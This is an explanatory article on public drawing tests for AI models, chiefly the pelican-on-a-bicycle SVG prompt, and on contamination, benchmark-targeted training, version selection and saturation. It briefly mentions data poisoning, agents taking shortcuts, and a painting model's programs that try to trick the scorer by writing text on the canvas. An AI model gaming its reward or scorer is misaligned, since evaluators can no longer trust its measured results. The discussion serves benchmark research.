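# Public drawing and visual tests for AI models: saturation, contamination and training on the test

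## Public drawing tests and what contamination means

A public drawing test is a short, openly published request for a picture that people give to different AI models to compare the results. The best known is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". In October 2024 the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, ran it through 16 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He chose it because he likes pelicans and was "pretty sure" that there was not yet an SVG of a pelican on a bicycle that could have been in the models' training data.

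The test depends on that second reason because a model with no such picture to copy has to put one together from what it has learned about birds, bicycles and code. The "(yet)" was apt, since the same post linked to the first batch of such files.

SVG is a picture format written as text, which is why a language model can draw in it at all. A crude pelican takes eight lines:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 120">
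  <circle cx="50" cy="90" r="25" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <circle cx="140" cy="90" r="25" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <polygon points="50,90 95,55 140,90" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <ellipse cx="95" cy="42" rx="24" ry="14" fill="grey"/>
  <circle cx="116" cy="27" r="9" fill="grey"/>
  <polygon points="124,23 155,30 123,32" fill="orange"/>
</svg>
```

Inside a web page, these lines produce two wheels, a triangle for a frame, an oval body, a head and a beak. The numbers give sizes and positions, with positions measured from the top left corner, so the body sits 95 units across and 42 down. Changing the 42 to 20 makes the bird hover above the bicycle, though the code is still valid. One of the first drawings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not much more detailed. Willison described two circles joined by a triangle, a grey oval, and a beak like "a yellow banana smile". AI Engineer's *What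 Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress*, a summary of a talk he gave in June 2025, attributes the difficulty to the bicycle's parts, which have to connect correctly, to the bird's awkward shape, and to a pose that no pelican's anatomy allows.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called test items, for comparing models. Researchers usually build benchmarks with many items, most of which have a reference answer and a scoring rule. *SVGenius* (2025), an academic benchmark, has 2,377 queries about understanding, editing and generating SVG files. The pelican test has one item, no reference answer and no scoring rule. Willison looks at the picture and writes down what he thinks.

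Willison still works that way. His *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* runs to November 2026, and a typical verdict, on the Chinese model GLM-5.4, is that the pelican is recognisable but the bicycle "doesn't look like it would steer". He now arranges the drawings in grids, one for each level of reasoning effort. The level can matter a good deal. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for 4 cents on its "high" setting. Its drawing on "xhigh" cost 24 cents, and he thought it competitive with the more expensive Gemini 4 Neon. Each cell holds only one drawing, so nobody can tell how much of a difference is due to chance.

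For his 2025 talk, Willison had the drawings compared by a judge model, an AI model that scores the outputs of others. According to AI Engineer, he had about 30 drawings by then, used GPT-4.1 Mini to judge 500 head-to-head comparisons for 18 cents, and turned the results into a chess-style ranking. He conceded that a stronger judge might have done better.

The test is fairly casual by design. In an April 2026 post about a small Qwen model that had drawn better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Willison called the benchmark a joke about how absurd it is to compare these models. He added that, oddly, more useful models had drawn better pelicans for most of the benchmark's history. That correlation is why other people took the benchmark seriously, and why it matters whether a laboratory has trained on it.

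### The unicorn, and other visual tests

An earlier drawing test used a unicorn instead of a pelican. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research, who had been generating unicorn stories for his daughter with a GPT-4 chatbot, asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, another language that describes pictures in code. Communications of the ACM reported that the result was primitive, but that Bubeck nearly fell off his chair. Others went on to run the test routinely. In *Unicorn-Test*, brsolo collects the answers of freely downloadable models to the prompt "Draw a unicorn in TikZ" and argues that nobody games the test "because it is too silly". In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) likewise put the chance of a laboratory training for pelicans at zero. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant this, because a few slides later he allowed that the laboratories might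 have been paying attention after all.

Image generators, which turn a written prompt directly into a picture, are usually tested on a long list of prompts, and a program marks the results. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 prompts, made by filling six templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions. The simplest prompts are for a photo of a single object, and the hardest are for two objects in different stated colours or in a stated position relative to each other. Object-detection software then checks that the right objects are there, in the right number, place and colour, and the image passes or fails as a whole.

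Visual question sets give the model an image instead of asking it to draw one. The model answers a question about the image, such as how many boats are in the harbour, and a program or a judge model compares the reply with a stored answer. A leaked item can include that answer, whereas the pelican prompt alone doesn't contain one.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), François Chollet designed ARC in 2019 to test fluid intelligence on novel tasks that memorisation would not help with.

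### What goes into a model, and what should stay out

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. SVG files are text, so any public one can end up in the training data. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training reinforces whatever led to the better ones. A pelican drawing could enter at either stage, though it is more likely to enter by accident in pretraining and by choice in post-training.

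The rule for testing machine learning models is much older than language models. As Moritz Hardt states it in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, developers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the first, and rank models on the second. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take shortcuts, calls training on the test set "the cardinal sin of ML evaluation". The rule is hard to enforce when developers train on the web, because whoever runs the test can't know or control what was in the model's training data. Hardt writes that a worse model that ranks higher "may have simply crammed better for the test".

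Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. Finding it does not establish that it changed the model's score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether a single verbatim copy among 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) gives a model any unfair advantage. The paper finds that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination, and that larger models benefit more from it than smaller ones where there is still room to improve.

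Benchmark-targeted training, often called benchmaxxing, is training meant to raise the score on one benchmark without using its test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 paper from the research group GAIR, makes nearly the same distinction between benchmaxxing and benchleaking, which it defines as training on a benchmark's own test examples, so that the score reflects recall. In benchmaxxing, the developer instead writes similar examples, tunes the model to the answer format or guesses what the grader rewards. A model trained on leaked items may recite test examples that appear nowhere in its input, as the paper found with some public models. A benchmaxxed model scores well on the original test but worse on new or altered versions.

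That scheme has no separate category for broad skill training, which is training on a whole kind of task, such as SVG drawing. This training improves results on the famous prompt and all related prompts. Scores would hold up on fresh variants, so by the paper's criteria it would count as ordinary, honest benchmarking, and in a sense it is.

Other papers use these terms more loosely. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), which concerns speech recognition, defines benchmaxxing by its effect, as a gain that comes from quirks of the benchmark rather than from better transcription. Memorised test items could count under that definition, but targeted training that improved transcription would not. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds the term "task contamination" for cases where the pretraining data includes a benchmark's training examples rather than its test items.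 A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it can solve the next one more automatically. The same might apply to drawing animals on vehicles.

### Three ways to a better pelican

Three hypothetical laboratories each have a new model that draws a pelican on a bicycle far better than its last one did. The first laboratory's pretraining data happened to include a web page with the famous prompt and a professional illustrator's SVG, along with many copies of that page from other sites. The second bought a few hundred drawings from a contractor, including pelicans standing, swimming and rowing and some bicycles with other riders, but no pelican on a bicycle. The third set out to improve all of its model's SVG drawing, from icons to floor plans.

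An evaluator cannot distinguish these using the pelican prompt alone. They also need a prompt of the same form with different content, such as a heron on a scooter, and a drawing prompt unrelated to animals or vehicles.

| What the laboratory did | Pelican on a bicycle | Heron on a scooter | Floor plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied pelican file (contamination) | Large rise; drawings may resemble the copied one | Little or no change | No change |
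| Purchased pelican drawings (benchmark-targeted training) | Large rise | Some rise, more if the prompt keeps the pelican or the bicycle | Little or no change |
| Programme for all SVG drawing (broad skill training) | Rise | Similar rise | Similar rise |

The first row holds only if the copied file contains a good drawing. Most of the early public answers to the prompt were bad. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) points out that a model trained on Willison's own collection would draw "some very weird looking pelicans". Training on bad drawings could leave the score unchanged or lower it.

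The second row depends on how wide a range of drawings the laboratory bought. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter, OtherShrezzing, imagined a data company selling a private set of well-drawn animals riding vehicles, made specifically for this test. This is speculation, but such a set could escape the check for cheating that Willison described in 2025, which was to try other creatures on other means of transport. He used a flamingo on a unicycle in April 2026. That check would catch training on a copied file or a narrow set of drawings. But a set covering the whole range of animals on vehicles would improve the flamingo and the heron about as much as the pelican, so only the floor plan would reveal the training.

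In the third case, the better pelican is real evidence that the model draws better in SVG. But it is a less useful hint than before about the model's other abilities, which were what people found interesting.

The best controlled evidence on how far real models follow the table comes from text tasks, and it is mixed. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on exact or reworded copies of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Training on exact copies from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points on the copied items and only 2.4 on the others, much as the table's first row predicts. Training on reworded copies had a broader effect, raising accuracy by 8.7 points on the matching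 items, by 7.2 points on the rest, and from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

Exact copies had a different effect on MuSR, a benchmark of stories that take several steps of reasoning to resolve. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on the copied half and about 87% on the half the model had not trained on. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those puzzles throughout. Presumably MuSR's items are similar enough that training on 125 of them teaches the model how to solve the rest. Animal-on-vehicle prompts also resemble one another. A single pelican file is much less training data than 125 items, so the first row probably still holds for one leaked drawing, but it becomes less reliable as more drawings from the same family leak.

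Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the texts in its training data that most resembled MuSR items without duplicating them. Accuracy hardly changed, at 68.6% with one batch and 65.3% with another. If drawing works the same way, buying assorted bird pictures would do little to improve the pelican drawing unless some of them involved the actual problem of seating a body on a machine.

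## How a shared prompt reaches a model's training

A laboratory can deliberately train for a test only if someone there has heard of it, and by 2026 the pelican test was well known. People post pelicans in Hacker News threads about new models and argue over them at length. Willison wrote in November 2025 that almost every time he shared a new drawing, someone asked how he knew that the laboratories weren't training for the test. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin has answered that question with a denial.

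AI companies have also put pelicans in their own publicity. Willison (2025) spotted one that appeared briefly in Google's I/O keynote in May 2025. Alexander Chen had written the animation in p5.js, a JavaScript drawing library, with help from Google's Gemini, so it was not simply a model's answer to the pelican prompt. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers*, found another pelican 1 minute and 59 seconds into an OpenAI video from September 2026. Two months later, Google showed a 3D browser game, built by Gemini 4 Carbon, in which the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on one of its bicycles. Willison (2026) found it on YouTube and in a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's Jeff Dean has posted a video of various animals on vehicles.

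These appearances prove that people at both companies know about the test, but not that anyone trained a model on it.

The prompt also reaches companies through ordinary use, because testing a hosted model means sending the prompt to the company that runs it. Claire Vo, who runs the product-planning service ChatPRD, found that pelican requests were among the common prompts from people abusing her free trials. Willison presumes these people wanted to find out which model the service used, since each family of models draws in a recognisable way. He has himself used pelicans to identify unnamed models.

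A shared prompt can affect a new model through web crawls, examples that the developer buys or generates, reinforcement learning on rendered pictures, another model's outputs, and the choice of which trained version to release.

### Published drawings in web crawls

A web crawler saves pages as text. A page about the pelican test may include the prompt, the SVG code of one model's attempt, and someone's opinion of the result. A model pretrained on that page learns from all of it, whatever its quality.

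Web crawls could hardly explain why pelican drawings improved at first, because most of the early public examples were bad. They are a more plausible explanation now that Willison's recent posts include dozens of competent pelicans. He began his review of one, by GPT-6.2 Astra, with "Good bicycle, good pelican". A crawl in late 2026 would collect many of these drawings, along with his remarks on what makes them good, such as feet on both sides of the frame and a proper pouch under the beak.

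This route leaves text in the training data. If the developer publishes that data, anyone can search it for the prompt or a particular file. Otherwise, an evaluator can only try to make the model reproduce something distinctive, such as an odd sequence of coordinates, and this may fail for a file that appeared once or twice.

Steve Cosman has tried to make the crawled material worse with a collection of mislabelled pictures, including a bear on a snowboard under the heading "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1" (Willison, 2026, *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*). This is a joke version of data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples where a developer will collect them. Willison approved, and conceded that most of the drawings he had published himself "count as poisoning too".

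A few such files may well have no effect. The crawler may miss them, or the developer may filter them out. Even if they get through, the model will also have trained on many correctly labelled bicycles, and later training on good drawings can override a bad association. But because the phrase "pelican riding a bicycle" is rare, a handful of files could be a noticeable share of the SVG files with that label, even if they are a tiny share of all training data.

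Research on poisoning has not settled whether the share or the number of bad examples matters more. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that the share mattered, since 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Earlier work had suggested that the absolute number mattered. Both mixtures were fine-tuning sets in which 40% of the examples were poisoned, whereas a few files would be a tiny share of a web crawl. Cosman's bear would be a problem mainly for a developer who searched for pelicans on bicycles and put the results into a small fine-tuning set without looking at the pictures.

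### Examples that the developer buys or generates

A developer who wants a model to draw better can pay illustrators for examples, or have a model generate thousands and keep the good ones. Each example pairs a request with a finished SVG file, and fine-tuning teaches the model to produce similar files for similar requests. Developers can also use existing datasets. Henry Fordjour Ansah of the University of New Orleans fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on a ready-made set of SVG examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward output that was correctly structured, matched the description and used compact code.

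The requests can come from users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A company that runs its model for the site on its own servers sees every prompt sent to that model. The paper estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined.

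*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested how much such data helps a model, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% while holding the total amount of fine-tuning fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the result does not carry over to the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a judge model instead of human voters. That objection is fair for the live site, but ArenaHard is the closer comparison for a fixed public test.

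Purchased training examples leave little evidence outside the company. On Hacker News, OtherShrezzing imagined a vendor selling examples of animals on vehicles, and Willison replied that someone would probably have tipped him off by now, "NDAs be damned". The lack of a tip is some evidence against a commercial product with several customers, but much weaker evidence against a set that one laboratory generated with its own model, since few people would know about it. Published data sets are easier to check, and at least one for image generators contains prompts much like GenEval's.

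### Reinforcement learning on rendered pictures

A developer can also improve drawings without having a single good one to copy. In August 2026 the designer Surya Narreddi published *Training AI to Paint with Code*, about a language model that paints watercolour flowers by writing JavaScript. His method is to run the code, have other models score the picture, and train on the score. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) reproduced it with public code and data. Each round of training goes like this:

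1. The model receives a request for a painting of a peach hibiscus and writes eight programs. It may use only 10 of the 47 methods in a library that imitates paint.
2. A web browser runs each program and produces a picture.
3. An automatic check rejects programs that fail to run, leave the canvas empty or try to trick the scorer, for example by writing text on the canvas.
4. A judge model compares each picture with four reference paintings, and the share of comparisons it wins makes up 60% of the reward. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of images, supplies another 30%. The rest is for passing the check and for writing longer code.
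5. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above the average of the eight.

In this process, the model receives only a number as feedback, never its own picture or a reference. Training on that number alone raised the average reward from 0.45 in the first third of a 110-step run to 0.72 in the last third. The number of very poor paintings, with a reward under 0.3, fell from 99 to 16.

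In a shorter run without the judge model, by contrast, about three quarters of the gain came from bad paintings becoming rare. The median painting in each step improved by 0.155, but the best one by only 0.034. The pelican test usually takes one drawing from each model, so such training could make the published pelican look far better even if the model's best pelican had barely changed.

The scoring also affects which instructions the model follows. Hugging Face asked for 15 to 30 painted shapes, but the model settled on an average of 7 to 9 because the number of shapes made almost no difference to the reward. Within each run, the paintings came to look like versions of the same flower. Hugging Face attributes this to the reference paintings, which all showed one subject, and expects that more varied output would need a more varied set.

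Large laboratories train image generators in a related way. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, to score the output of Alibaba's image generator during reinforcement learning. The same loop can work for SVG if a renderer first turns the code into a picture.

A developer could use this method to train a model for the pelican test just by adding the test's one-sentence prompt to the list of training prompts. That would be contamination, since the prompt is the test item, even if the data contained no pelican drawings. A search for copied SVG files would find nothing, and outsiders can rarely see the list of prompts.

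If a model's drawings all converge on whatever a scorer rewards, that might be a hint that the model was trained against that scorer. Willison has noticed that GPT-6 Astra "really does believe" in red neckerchiefs for its pelicans. That habit could come from a scorer that gives decorated birds higher marks, or from a few pelicans in scarves in the training data.

### Another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The developer might send the stronger model a million varied requests and fine-tune the new model on the answers. If the pelican prompt is among them, the new model learns to draw the stronger model's pelican. Even if it is not, the new model may pick up the stronger model's general drawing style, including its colours, its layout and how it joins a wing to a handlebar.

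Distillation can overlap with the render-and-score method. Hugging Face's 178 reference paintings all came from four other models, 64 of them from GLM-5.2 and 57 from Kimi K3. The hibiscus painter never trained directly on the code for those paintings, but the judge rewarded it for beating them in their own style. Xu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained makes the attempts and a teacher model corrects them.

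Style is the most visible trace. Willison reports that the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 drew pelicans unlike those from other models, including one on a cyberpunk bicycle. The pelicans from GLM-5.3 and 5.4 look much more like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he calls the change between 5.2 and 5.3 "pretty stark". Training on those companies' outputs would explain this, as would a similar judge model, a similar set of purchased drawings, or a crawl that picked up more of the same public pelicans. Willison does not say what he thinks caused it.

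A style that nearly all models share is even weaker evidence. In OtherShrezzing's thread, Willison agreed that the pelicans tend to ride left to right on a red bicycle, and he found both details interesting. Other commenters pointed out that cyclists normally photograph a bicycle from the chain side, which makes it face right, and that pictures of moving things often run left to right. Models could learn the direction from ordinary photographs without seeing each other's drawings. Nobody in the thread had as good an explanation for the red.

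### Choosing the version that scores best

The last route is the choice of which model to release. A developer usually finishes with several candidates that differ in their training settings or mix of examples. If it releases the one that scores highest on a public test, the test has influenced the product even if the training data contained no pelicans.

The published score will also tend to be too high. Suppose N versions are equally good, and each one's score is its true level plus random noise with standard deviation *s*. The developer picks the version with the highest score, which is usually a lucky one. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest score exceeds the true level by an average of 0.56*s* when N is 2, 1.54*s* when N is 10, 1.87*s* when N is 20 and 2.25*s* when N is 50.

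If a judge marks pelican drawings out of 100 and the marks for one model have a standard deviation of 8, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will score about 12 points too high on average. Averaging four drawings per version halves the standard deviation, which reduces the error to about 6 points. The same arithmetic applies when a company generates ten pelicans from one model and puts the best one in its launch video.

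In practice the versions also differ in quality. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 17 points above the average version, with half of that lead due to noise.

Singh and colleagues found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where companies could test several unnamed versions of a model and release only the one they preferred, without publishing the others' scores. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43.

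Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site. As an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere vision model without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them in the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the highest score favors copies that scored high by chance. If the margins, about 21 points either way, are the usual 95% ranges, *s* is about 11 points. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22.

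The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points from testing 10. The site's operators objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation simply drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. Singh and colleagues' paper now describes simulating individual votes and calculating scores from them. LMArena's simulation, using real data from the site, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

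Much of this gap arises because the two sides counted different things. With 3,000 votes per model, the noise is smaller than in Cohere's experiment, and 11 points is roughly what the formula gives for 50 identical versions. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions needs a spread of about 27 points, more than noise alone would produce with that many votes. Most of that spread presumably comes from real differences between the simulated versions. The operators don't regard the gain from those differences as a distortion, because they consider helping a company find its best model "part of a benchmark's job".

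Whether they are right depends on what "best" means. A version that Arena voters truly prefer should get a higher Arena score, but it may not be better at anything else. The same is true of a version chosen for its pelican drawings.

LMArena's best argument is that the error from selecting a version with a lucky score shrinks after release, because the site keeps collecting votes and the new ones played no part in the selection. How quickly the error shrinks depends on whether the old votes stay in the score. If 2,000 votes from before the release stay in and 2,000 new ones arrive, half of the error is left. For companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena said it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

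It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues had found no private versions from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could test privately. In an earlier reply, the operators had stressed that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison found that reply disappointing because it did not address companies choosing their highest-scoring version and not disclosing the other results.

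Meta appears to have gone further with Llama 4. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The combined scores would therefore not describe any single model.

Selection leaves no trace in the training data. Singh and colleagues found the private versions by scraping battles from the site while the tests were running, but they could not see those versions' final scores. Outsiders can, however, retest the released model, which removes the part of the score that came from luck.

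### A failed pelican and its repair

In December 2026, China Telecom was publicly embarrassed when an animation of a pelican riding a bicycle, made by its open model Xing 4.1, spread online. 快科技's *中国电信自研AI生成鹈鹕骑车翻车！高管承认有短板* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the bicycle was embedded in the pelican's body and that people joked it was the ugliest AI work in history.

He Zhongjiang, who runs the company's AI subsidiary, answered questions about it at an industry conference. According to IT之家's *中国电信高管回应大模型生成“鹈鹕骑车”视频翻车* (2026), he said he had found the clip funny too, and complained that nobody shares the good results. An internal review had found that the model's 3D animation was unstable, and he promised a large improvement in a version due early the next month. He added that the current model could already make decent 3D animations with a better prompt or a good harness, the software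 around a model that gives it instructions and tools.

This is an unusually clear case of a company promising to fix a weakness that the pelican test had exposed. He promised steadier 3D animation rather than a better pelican. The team could keep that promise by training the model on thousands of scenes in which one object has to rest on another without passing through it. A model that learned this would also do better with a heron on a scooter or a cup on a table.

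The team could also train the model on a few hundred good pelican animations, or repeatedly render and score its answers to the failed prompt, rewarding better ones, until the bicycle no longer overlapped the bird. Either would be quicker and would fix the fault in the clip everyone had seen. But a model rewarded for one subject may learn little else, as the hibiscus painter's repeated flower suggests. A new harness might improve the result without any training, for example by having the model check a rendered frame and correct its code, but people who downloaded the model and ran it without the harness would still get the original fault.

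The company is mostly under pressure to improve how the model draws a pelican on a bicycle, rather than how it draws in general, because people will try that prompt first on the new version.

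## When a public visual test stops separating models

A test is saturated when it no longer separates the models that people want to compare. This can happen even if the test hasn't leaked. The best models may all score so close to the maximum that only noise separates them. The scorer, whether a program or a judge model, may fail to recognise good work. Or the test may still rank models correctly at its own task, but that ranking may no longer predict their other abilities well.

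When a test stops separating models, people often suspect that laboratories have trained on it. That is one possible cause, but better models, an outdated scorer or a change in what people use models for can have the same effect. Training on a test also does not necessarily saturate it. After training on exact copies of half of the MuSR stories, Olmo 3 still missed about one in eight of them. If only one laboratory trains on leaked items, its model may stand out from the others more than before.

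Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. They call a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and also near the benchmark's practical ceiling. If the scores bunch together lower down, they call it stagnation. If leaks are the main cause of saturation, public benchmarks should saturate faster than private ones, but the study found little difference. This is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

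### Scores near the ceiling

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* prompts right, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

GenEval has 553 prompts. For a model that gets 95% of them right, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 553) = 0.0093, or about 0.9 percentage points. Comparing two such models combines the errors of both, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 1.3 points. By the usual 95% standard, the gap must be 1.96 times that, about 2.6 points or 14 prompts, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

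The noise is larger in the middle of the scale, where two models near 50% would have to differ by about 5.9 points to be told apart. But those models can still improve by about 50 points, while models at 95% can improve by only five. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) says that papers using GenEval usually report gains of 2 to 3 points over earlier models. Chance alone could often produce gains that small.

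The 2.6-point figure is a rough guide. Both models get the same prompts, so if they tend to fail on the same ones, comparing them prompt by prompt can detect a smaller gap. Akhtar and colleagues use a much stricter rule, under which the two models would have to differ by about 12 points. They replace *n* with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating their study.

An image generator also draws a different picture each time it gets the same prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image generators, estimated the noise from scoring one image per prompt at 1.3 points for one model and 2.4 for another. Averaging four images per prompt halved the noise, as expected, since it falls with the square root of the number of images.

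With one pelican from each model, *n* is 1. Suppose one model draws an acceptable pelican 95% of the time and another 70% of the time. In about two thirds of comparisons, both drawings will be acceptable and the models will look equally good. The better model will win 28.5% of the time, and the worse one 3.5%. A gap of that size would typically pass the 95% standard only with about 16 drawings from each model. Willison learns more from a drawing than whether it is acceptable, since he can see how well the bird sits on the frame, but he still can't tell from one drawing how the next would turn out.

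The best models can already score close to the maximum on a test when it is published. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

Leaks are an unlikely explanation, because the Google team wrote new questions for the test and published only about a fifth of them. The team also tried to exclude questions that were already too easy. In May and June 2026, it kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A single mistake by the weakest model could therefore keep an easy question in the test, so scores were probably fairly high from the start.

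Kelly and colleagues separated the models again by requiring each one to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Under this scoring, the top five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this spread arises because errors compound over several answers. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time will get four answers in a row right 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time will do so 92% of the time, which widens a two-point gap to seven.

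Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The same scoring method would suit the pelican drawing test, with each model making ten drawings and being judged by its worst.

### A scorer that misses good work

GenEval grades images with a detector called Mask2Former, which outlines the objects it finds and gives each a confidence score. An object normally counts if its score is above 0.3. When the prompt specifies how many objects to draw, the threshold is 0.9, because the detector otherwise finds too many. To check positions, the program compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects. To check colours, it cuts out each object, places it on a grey background, and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose between colour names.

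This worked well in 2023, when Ghosh and colleagues found that the program agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. The program already had trouble with objects that have holes in them, overlapping objects of the same type, and clip art.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer image generators, collecting 23,226 human judgements on eight models. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, scored 44.8% from the program and 42.5% from people. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% from the program and 93.1% from people, a gap of 17.7 points. They call this benchmark drift. The detector learned from COCO, a set of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It labelled one newer model's well-drawn dining table as a bench.

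Many recent image generators do better if the prompt is first expanded into a more detailed one. With such rewritten prompts, the four models that the paper classes as state of the art scored as follows:

| Model | GenEval's program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 87.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 82.1% | 96.7% |

The human raters' scores for these models differ by at most 1.9 points, and chance could explain a difference of up to 2.6, so the test has reached its ceiling. The program's scores differ by up to 7.6 points and appear to leave room for improvement. A researcher who saw only the program's scores would conclude that GenEval still separates these models and would rank Qwen-Image first, although the human raters put it last.

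The program's scores can also hide a real difference between models. With the original prompts, people scored Gemini 5.4 points higher than Bagel, a larger gap than chance would explain, but the program scored Bagel 3.4 points higher.

A 2026 audit found the same fault in another set of images. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a method that turns a prompt into a checklist, checks each picture against it, and edits or redraws the picture if anything is missing. GenEval's program marked 227 of the method's images wrong, but GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (84%). The accepted images showed a backpack and a black teddy bear that the detector had missed, and a green tennis racket that the program had called brown.

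The scores for each type of prompt imply about 2,200 images. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, the method's score should have been about 98% instead of 90%. But GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, and it did not check the images the program passed, some of which may be wrong.

Mun and colleagues also had a reason to prefer another test. Their method scored 90.0% on GenEval, behind two rivals at 96.3% and 96.4%, but it scored 71.5% on GenEval 2, well ahead of the same rivals at 52.2% and 41.6%. They did not audit the rivals' images, so the audit can't show which method should have scored highest on GenEval. The evidence that the program fails to credit good images is stronger, because Kamath and colleagues had already found the same problem using human judges.

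Kamath and colleagues built a replacement, GenEval 2, which has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each. One of the harder prompts describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. By human judgement, the best model met 85.3% of the individual requirements but got only 35.8% of the prompts completely right. Most of that drop is expected, because a model with an independent 85% chance of meeting each requirement would get a ten-requirement prompt completely right only 20% of the time.

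The new scorer sends a vision-language model a separate question about each requirement and combines the probabilities of the right answers. It ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did. But it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6% on whole prompts, while people gave it 31.0%, so the new scorer also has a large error, this time in the model's favour.

Newer judges can drift as well. Kamath and colleagues tested three vision-language models from different dates, using an older method based on a single question about the whole picture. Each model's judgments matched people's well for image generators released before it, but less well for later ones. Asking about each requirement separately reduced the problem, though they warn that it could return over a longer period.

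Some researchers still use the old program. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, from November 2026, reports GenEval scores from the original detector.

### The pelican's lost link to other abilities

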